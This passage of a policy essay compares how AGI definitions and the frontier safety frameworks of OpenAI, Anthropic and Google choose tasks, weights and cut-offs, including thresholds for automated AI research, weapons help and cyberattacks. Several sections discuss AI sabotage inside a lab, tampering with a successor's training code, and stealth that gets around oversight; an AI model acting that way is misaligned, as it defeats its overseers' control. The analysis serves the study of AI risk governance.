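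The Charter's aggregation rule is a weighted average in which the system scores 1 on each task where it outperforms people and 0 on every other task. The system crosses the threshold when this average is greater than 0.5. The margin on each task doesn't matter, so a system passes if it narrowly beats people at 51% of the work and is useless at the rest, but scores 0 if it is slightly worse than people at everything.

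Wages are an awkward weight because AI changes them. If AI makes translation almost free, people will earn less from translating, and a system will get less credit for being good at it. An assessor could avoid this by using the wages of a fixed year, but the Charter doesn't specify one. It also leaves open whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones.

The Charter publicly commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting another safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. It gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI would have to forecast when a system will meet the definition of AGI, so the meaning of "most" in that definition could matter years before any system qualifies. Including physical work would delay the trigger if robots improve more slowly than software. OpenAI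 itself judges whether the condition holds.

### The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft

A contract with Microsoft gave the definition more immediate consequences. OpenAI licensed its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft when Microsoft invested in it in 2019. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

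The contract became public as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract uses the Charter's wording but makes it singular: "a highly autonomous system". A group of specialised systems that together did most work might therefore satisfy the Charter but not the contract.

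A 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit test. In December 2024, The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given investors, that AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the older test, so a system would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

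A profit test weights each task by what OpenAI can earn from it. Skill at pure mathematics would count for little if few customers paid for it. The result also depends on competitors, because a system that could do nearly all human work might earn modest profits if several companies sold equally good ones. When The Information published its report, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so actual profits of $100 billion were many years away. But the reported wording required only the "ability" to generate them, so AGI might be declared on the basis of projections.

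Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it prematurely, according to Fortune. Under the new agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that month, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Several terms depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to offer programmers access to the models, lasted until AGI.
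- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement lasted until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft also kept rights to models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI, so it would lose less from a declaration than before. OpenAI still controlled the earliest date the threshold could be crossed, because the panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had made. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies didn't disclose the panel's members, its criteria or what AGI meant. In February 2026 a joint statement from OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, again without describing them.

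Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI to determine what the companies owe each other. Willison infers that the AGI clause is dead. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but its fixed dates and payment cap leave few terms that could depend on whether OpenAI has reached it.

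Amazon's investment in OpenAI may contain a similar condition. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report that $35 billion of the money could depend on either an AGI milestone or a stock-market listing. Later filings list two events that would oblige Amazon to invest the rest, and one is a stock-market listing. GeekWire found that the definition of the other, a "Mandatory Funding Event", is redacted, so it might be an AGI milestone, but the filings don't confirm it.

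The executives who agreed to these terms were sceptical of the concept. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", The Decoder notes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed 10% growth in the world economy as a different measure, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. That measure weights tasks by output and includes physical production. It also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI, so a very capable system could exist for years before growth reaches 10%.

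### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes several cut-offs instead of one. It rates a system by comparing it with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The lowest level, "Emerging", requires performance equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's, and the paper places the chatbots of 2023 there.

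Morris and colleagues define levels of AGI over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system reaches a level if it performs at that level on most of these tasks, but they don't specify what proportion counts as "most". When a system's performance is uneven across tasks, that proportion can matter more than the percentile. Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and the 30th on the other 40%. It is a Virtuoso AGI if "most" means more than half, but it doesn't reach even the lower Competent level if "most" means 80%.

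A system would get its highest rating if it had to reach a level on only one task, and its lowest if it had to reach that level on every task. Google DeepMind's rule falls between the two. The levels are a vocabulary for describing progress, and Google DeepMind attached no contractual rights or duties to them.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, gives its weights as numbers. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its task set comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from statistical patterns in people's test results and which most major intelligence tests now follow.

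One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones and build their ten abilities from the rest. Smell, touch and bodily movement therefore have zero weight. Assessors score each of the ten abilities out of 10 points, using tasks adapted from psychological tests for people.

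| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues first published GPT-5's total as 58% and later as 57%. They chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, but acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. They reject economic value as a measure because a technology can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has.

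*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that when the list of abilities is based on an existing theory, nobody can drop an ability after seeing a system fail at it without openly revising the definition. The paper also distinguishes the theory, which originated independently, from the weights and tests, which Hendrycks and colleagues later chose specifically for AI. The evidence behind the theory supports the list of abilities much better than it supports weighting each one at 10%.

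Another score based on the same theory has very different weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the total weight to the average of a system's results in quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, and the other half to sensory and motor ability. A system that reasoned perfectly but couldn't sense or move would score 50%.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the skills within each ability unequally. Recognising speech is worth 4 points, while planning and adapting to unstated rules are worth 1 each. If every skill within an ability counted equally, GPT-5's score for auditory processing would fall from 60% to 33%, because the model transcribed speech well but scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement. Its total score would fall from 57% to 53%.

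Modest changes to the ten main weights also have fairly small effects. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* condenses the abilities into two dimensions and assigns vision and hearing to neither. Leaving out vision and hearing would raise GPT-5's total to 59%. Leaving out long-term memory storage would raise it to 63%, while doubling its weight would lower the total to 52%. Extreme weights could produce any total from 0% to 100%, because GPT-5 has full marks in two abilities and zero in long-term memory storage.

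### The zero for long-term memory

Long-term memory storage is the ability to retain new information from experience. Sample tasks include recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday and applying a format that coworkers discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues scored both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at zero on this ability and called it perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI.

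"A Definition of AGI" warns that its total score can hide a missing ability. A system that scored 90% but had no memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", so the paper recommends publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. It also compares intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. The total doesn't reflect that limit because it is an average, so a part that is missing altogether lowers it by only 10 points.

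Newer models are harder to score on memory. In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which can keep notes during long programming jobs and search earlier parts of its work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and search tools as workarounds that hide the lack of a real memory. An assessor who agrees might give Astra's notes no points, while one who cares only whether the system recalls yesterday's conversation might give several.

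Progress in mathematics can't make up the difference, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points for it. A model that proves new theorems therefore gets no more credit than one that reliably solves exam questions.

### Fourati's re-scoring

Fourati kept the ten scores and their equal weights but replaced the average with the generalised mean, because a serious weakness in one ability can limit the others. In people, for example, a weak working memory limits reasoning and learning.

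In symbols, Fourati's measure is the average of the generalised mean, Aₚ, over exponents from −1 to 1:

A = ½ ∫₋₁¹ Aₚ dp

This is half the area under the curve of Aₚ, because the range is two units wide.

| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the range | 7% | 24% |

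The same test results put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI with the ordinary average, but less than a quarter of the way with Fourati's measure. Both show large progress since GPT-4, with GPT-5 scoring about twice as high on the ordinary average and more than three times as high on Fourati's measure.

Most of the fall comes from the zero for memory storage. Fourati also simulates a future model with 30% in memory storage and GPT-5's scores in everything else. The ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, but the geometric mean would rise from about 15% to 54% if the calculation starts from the corrected total of 57%.

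The size of the fall also depends on the minimum score of one millionth that replaces the zero. The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so this tiny number has a large effect, although Fourati considers it small enough not to distort them. With a minimum of 1%, the geometric mean is 39%. Fourati's overall measure rises from about 23% to 36%, again with the corrected scores. No memory test of this kind could distinguish an ability of one millionth from one of 1%, so the figure of 24% is much less precise than it looks.

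Fourati supports the lower figure by pointing out that it is closer to results on difficult reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on another hard test. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. An easier test would have matched the higher figure. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, but few people would say it is 95% of the way to AGI.

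Fourati shows that the score depends on the aggregation rule. The calculation can't establish which rule is right, because that depends on what someone wants to use the system for. A months-long project may fail without durable memory, but translating a letter doesn't require it.

The choice of rule also has no effect on the crossing date that Hendrycks and colleagues imply. In their scheme, AGI corresponds to a score of 100%, and no ability can score higher than that. The average, the geometric mean and Fourati's measure therefore reach 100% only when all ten abilities do. The weights make no difference either, as long as none is zero. A shortfall in any one ability keeps a system below the threshold, just as it would under a rule that counted only the lowest score.

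The rules give different dates at any lower cut-off. A policy requiring new safeguards at a score of 50% would have applied to GPT-5 under the ordinary average but not under Fourati's measure.

### The definitions compared

| Definition | Task set | Weights | Aggregation rule | Cut-off | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work, with no exclusion of physical work | Unstated: could be tasks, hours or wages | Share of work at which AI outperforms people | "Most" | Promise to stop competing and assist another project |
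| Microsoft contract, 2019 | Same as the Charter, but for a single system | Unstated | Same as the Charter | "Most" | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| Reported terms of 2023 | Commercially valuable work and whatever earns profit | Profit, for the financial test | Both tests, according to The Decoder | "Most" work and about $100 billion | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| Expert panel, October 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Panel's judgement | Undisclosed | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and research rights, until April 2026 |
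| *Levels of AGI* | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Unstated | Level reached on most tasks | Median skilled adult for "Competent" | Nothing binding |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | 10% each | Average | 100% | Nothing binding |
| Fourati | Same ten abilities | 10% each | Generalised mean, averaged over exponents from −1 to 1 | 100% | Nothing binding |

### Whether AGI has arrived

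OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It didn't call Astra AGI in the launch post, but it did declare that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Hendrycks and colleagues had already listed AI that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, as separate developments that could come before or after AGI. A developer that waited for AGI before adding safeguards could therefore add them too late.

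Outside experts quoted in OpenAI's launch post were enthusiastic, but their comments don't settle whether Astra is AGI. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, said Astra had effectively reached human parity on the latest of them, but that is one benchmark. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI described the "end of one era, start of another", which is compatible with any of the definitions.

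People can reasonably disagree about whether Astra is AGI, because it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Someone who defines AGI as the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles has a good case that it has arrived. Anyone who follows the Charter and counts physical work can reasonably object that a model that acts only through a computer can't lay bricks or wash a patient. Mollick's November 2026 definition avoids that objection by covering intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, but applying it still requires judging what counts as most of them.

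OpenAI's leaders have shifted attention to other milestones. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they said they would "define what that means" when the time came. This goal covers one occupation instead of the whole economy, but it leaves open how to weight the tasks within that occupation, because a researcher chooses questions as well as writing code.

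Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each further step. The companies would need a scale to mark those steps. Scores that stop at human level, like those of Hendrycks and colleagues, wouldn't work because every system beyond that level would get 100%.

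## What the laboratories' safety frameworks count

Unlike the definitions of AGI, the frontier safety frameworks set separate levels for different routes to severe harm, so each threshold has its own task set. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. Version 2 dates from April 2025, but most of the document dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical level. It announced a revision in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity.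 OpenAI confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its training practices.

### Thresholds for automating AI research

All three companies set thresholds for AI that does AI research. Anthropic does so because faster AI research could make every other threat develop very quickly. Its threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but these fields have zero weight in practice because for now Anthropic assesses only AI research, where it expects models to be strong and finds their ability easier to judge.

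A model can cross Anthropic's threshold in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these make a 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. In general, if a normal year multiplies the total by g, a year at r times the normal rate multiplies it by

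gʳ

The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It is enough for Anthropic to expect this doubling. Growth from hiring more people or buying more computers doesn't count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it brings about a new model generation in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives the example of making the step from its o1 model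 to o3 in four weeks.

If progress in a normal year is 9-fold, Anthropic's illustrative figure, then a year at double the normal rate would bring 81-fold progress, and a year at five times the rate would bring about 59,000-fold (9⁵). The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines.

Google also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. Google doesn't specify how much faster. A model reaches the automation level when it could take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable cost.

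| Threshold | What counts | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | All the work of the research staff | Full replacement at up to five times the cost |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Rate of progress in AI capabilities | Double |
| OpenAI, High | Overall benefit to researchers | Equal to one mid-career engineer for each |
| OpenAI, Critical (agent) | Work of a research scientist | "Superhuman" |
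| OpenAI, Critical (speed) | Time to produce a new model generation | One fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
| Google, acceleration | Rate of AI progress | "Substantially" faster than before |
| Google, automation | All the work of a research team | Full automation at comparable cost |

### Rules about every task and rules about the outcome

Anthropic's substitution condition and Google's automation level are weakest-result rules: a system crosses the threshold only when it is good enough at the necessary task it does worst. A system might write excellent code and analyse data well but be poor at deciding which experiment deserves a month of computing time. Such a system can't replace the whole research staff, because somebody still has to make that decision. Getting better at code won't help it cross the threshold, so a system with uneven abilities tends to cross late.

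Google's phrase "any team" doesn't make entirely clear which tasks count. The usual reading is that the model could do the work of whichever team Google picked, so every team's work counts. If one team is enough, the model could cross the threshold as soon as it mastered the research that is easiest to automate. The frameworks also set different cost limits, so a model that did the whole staff's work at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's condition but presumably not Google's.

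The acceleration rules contain no list of tasks. What a task counts for depends on how much it holds up the research. In a simple model, the steps of a project follow one another, and AI does a share f of the work (measured by the time it used to take) k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI worked instantly, it would need to take over tasks that made up 50% of the original time to double the overall speed, and 80% to increase it fivefold. If it worked ten times faster than people, the shares would be about 56% and 89%. Each task is weighted by the share of time it takes, and the slowest remaining steps dominate the result, as in a harmonic mean.

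Real research has steps that run in parallel, and Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. The model still shows why a jagged system would probably meet Anthropic's acceleration condition first. Such a system could double the speed of research while people did nearly half of the original work, but it couldn't replace them all.

Anthropic's condition concerns progress in "aggregate capabilities", so an assessor who measures that progress with test results has to combine many of them into one index, which again requires task weights. Suppose scores in mathematics rise three times as fast as before, while scores in office work rise at the old rate. With equal weights, the index rises twice as fast as before (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1). With 80% of the weight on office work, it rises only 1.4 times as fast. Measuring progress by computing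 power and algorithmic efficiency, as in Anthropic's example, avoids the need for task weights, but it measures what goes into a model instead of what the model can do.

In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the condition so that a company does not cross the threshold if AI only offsets a slowdown in progress from other sources. The overall rate would stay the same, although without AI it might have fallen to a third. Anthropic excluded this case because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. A company could therefore owe most of its progress to AI without crossing the threshold. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

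### From an entry-level researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that triggered more testing, because it no longer thought that level of ability required stronger safeguards. At the same time it added a threshold for AI research, which it split in two in March 2025.

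*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the two levels. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both with a single threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. This could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. The current policy also includes the substitution condition, which covers the whole research staff.

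Under a weakest-result rule, adding tasks can lower the combined result but never raise it. Moving from the work of a junior researcher to the work of the whole staff can therefore make a model cross the threshold later, but not earlier. Choosing a research direction, which entry-level staff seldom do, used to have zero weight, but a model must now be able to do it to cross the threshold. The old policy already had an acceleration threshold, so the change removed what was probably the earlier of two warnings.

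Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out AI R&D-4 with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had just decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold. It had also promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

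Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that one company can't keep the overall risk low alone. If it paused while less careful developers continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research and the least careful would set the pace. Williams and Freund also report a second argument, that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause.

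In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that a risk is low but has no compelling evidence that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make the case for low risk. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". He also saw no plausible way to build the protections for the next levels within about two years without pausing development or coming close to it, and felt that this put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments.

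These arguments support changing what happens after a crossing, but they don't show that an entry-level researcher's work was the wrong set of tasks. A better argument against those tasks comes from a note to the May 2025 version, in which Anthropic explained that the main danger at AI R&D-4 was sabotage by AI systems inside the company. An entry-level researcher's job is a poor guide to this danger because a model could be bad at interpreting experiments and still be able to tamper with the code that trains its successor.

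Version 3 has a separate threshold for sabotage, which applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to act on their own and conceal what they do. In effect, Anthropic moved from weighting the tasks of a job to weighting the abilities and access that sabotage requires. A model could reach the new threshold before the old one, and the same model could be above it at a company that gives it wide access but not at one that gives it less.

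But crossing the threshold now has lighter consequences. If a model had reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to acceptable levels. Anthropic now recommends a "strong argument" of this kind to the whole industry but doesn't commit to providing one unconditionally. It does publish risk reports every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed the threshold.

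Williams and Freund were critical at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but came to see the change more favourably. They prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that maintains promises it won't fulfil, though they object that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic let people believe its commitments were more binding than they were, but answers that a rigid commitment can force a company into measures that turn out to be bad for safety.

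### Criticism of OpenAI's Critical level

A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes three main complaints about OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement: it comes too late, nobody can measure it, and OpenAI alone decides whether a model has reached it.

The complaint that OpenAI's threshold comes too late rests on its requirement that progress be five times as fast for several months. If "several" means six, OpenAI would make about two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to act, which the post rounds up to three. Six months at Anthropic's doubled rate would be one year's worth of progress, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait that long because it can act on an expected doubling. The post dismisses the other route to Critical, a superhuman research agent, because by then AI would already do research better than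 the best people.

OpenAI's High level comes earlier than Critical, but for self-improvement it requires only stronger security controls. Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The complaint about lateness therefore holds for the level that would slow development.

The post points out that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to tell when two improvements are equivalent, or specify how long "several months" is. It also cites an estimate of how quickly the algorithms for the first stage of training become more efficient. The estimate's 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold range, and the post suggests that a fivefold acceleration might be within the uncertainty of such measurements.

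This evidence complicates the post's preference for an earlier threshold, because a threefold uncertainty would make a doubling harder to detect than a fivefold acceleration. Comparing two periods with the same method would cancel some of the error, but probably not all of it. A developer that wants to act early on this kind of measure has to rely on weaker evidence.

According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model. The author would prefer an independent body to call a halt when the models' time horizon reaches two months.

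Another objection is that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do this only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor, and judges that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. The clause can change which safeguards apply after a model crosses a threshold, but it doesn't affect when the model crosses it.

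### Biological weapons and scarce expertise

The biological thresholds depend on whom the model helps. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and deploy them. OpenAI's High level similarly concerns novices and known threats.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which the company revised in May 2026, concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates. Anthropic regards such a team's main barrier as expertise that only a few hundred specialists have. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to complete all the work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of those specialists. The threshold covers only weapons that could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as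 COVID-19.

This makes scarce expertise the bottleneck task and gives no weight to steps the team could already do. To put it in symbols, let sᵢ be how well the model does step i and tᵢ how well the team does it alone. If the team uses whichever is better at each step, and every step is necessary, the combined result is

A = minᵢ max(sᵢ, tᵢ)

Suppose a job has three steps. The team scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 on them, and the model scores 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The better scores are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so A is 0.7 and the model crosses a cut-off of 0.6, although its own average is only 0.43. Raising its second score from 0.4 to 0.7 would change nothing. For novices who score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 alone, A is 0.3, and the same model stays well below the threshold. (People and models may also do better together than either does alone, which this formula ignores.)

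The abilities that count depend on who is using the model, so a model can be dangerous in the hands of experts before it is much use to novices, or the other way round.

OpenAI's Critical level for biology combines two kinds of rule. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. Under the first rule, the expert can make up for the model's weaknesses. Under the second, no human helps, so every tᵢ is zero and every step counts, including the physical ones.

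The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. For its High level, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for its novel weapons threshold is the best AI models of 2023, and Google's baseline for its levels is a world without generative AI. Help that models could already give in 2023 therefore counts towards OpenAI's and Google's thresholds but not towards Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

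The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* questions the cut-off for High, because it isn't clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or 100% of them. Among a million people with the relevant basic training, that is the difference between 100 people and all of them. Google comes closer to a risk threshold, because its level requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. But Google doesn't give a number either.

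OpenAI tests models on five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It gives no rule for combining the results. Automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have crossed the threshold, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The company prioritizes biological tests and also uses them as indicators for chemical weapons, so a model's skill at chemistry may have little direct weight.

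### Cyberattacks

OpenAI sets two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical, and a model can reach each by meeting either of two conditions. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of relevant security flaws. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general instruction.

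A model crosses the threshold if it meets either of the two conditions, but each is demanding. A model that could break into one vital system but not many would not meet the condition about unknown flaws, even if that single attack could do enormous damage. It could cross only by carrying out a complete and novel attack. OpenAI's description of Astra matches the condition about unknown flaws.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises the objection that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's wording for High leaves some room for this, because it refers to removing bottlenecks "including" by automation. The wording for Critical leaves almost no room for it, so a model that made a skilled attacker ten times as productive but needed guidance at each step wouldn't reach that threshold.

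A model reaches Google's cyber level if the help it gives human attackers with high-impact attacks is enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. A model could therefore reach Google's level as an assistant but remain below OpenAI's Critical level until it could work alone.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its current policy. According to Williams and Freund, earlier versions listed cyber operations under "active assessment" but never as a formal category, and version 3.0 removed the references to them. They suggest that Anthropic may consider cyber risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Skill at cyberattacks can still matter for Anthropic's other thresholds, for example if a model could use it for sabotage.

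### Google's minimal sets and tracked levels

To find the "minimal set of capabilities" for a critical level, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. A model that lacked any one capability in a minimal set could not cause harm by that route.

If there are several routes, a model needs every ability on at least one of them. The combined result is the weakest score on each route, and then the strongest of those:

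A = max over routes (min over the abilities on the route)

Suppose one route needs abilities on which a model scores 0.9 and 0.4, and another needs abilities on which it scores 0.7 and 0.65. The weakest scores on the two routes are 0.4 and 0.65, and A is the higher of these, 0.65. The score of 0.9 doesn't affect A because the other ability on that route scores only 0.4. Finding a new route can raise A but can't lower it, so better research into threats can lead to an earlier crossing even if the model hasn't changed.

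The published levels for biology and cyberattacks describe the resulting harm and leave the list of such abilities to Google's internal threat modelling. Readers can therefore see the method but can't check which tasks have a weight.

In version 3.1, Google introduced tracked capability levels, which cover significant risks that arise before a model reaches a critical level. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both levels concern attackers with low to medium resources. The tracked level requires a material risk of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". This mainly lowers the cut-off, although different tasks may matter for smaller attacks.

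The other tracked level concerns misalignment and requires both situational awareness (the ability to discover and use facts about where and how the model is running) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight). Even perfect situational awareness can't make up for a lack of stealth. A model reaches the level if Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. The burden of proof therefore also affects the crossing date, because uncertain evidence is enough to put a model above the level.

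Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google finds that it is still far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold. This changes when the closer examination begins, but not how the critical level is defined.

### Dangers without a threshold

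A company can also give an entire kind of harm zero weight by not tracking it. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

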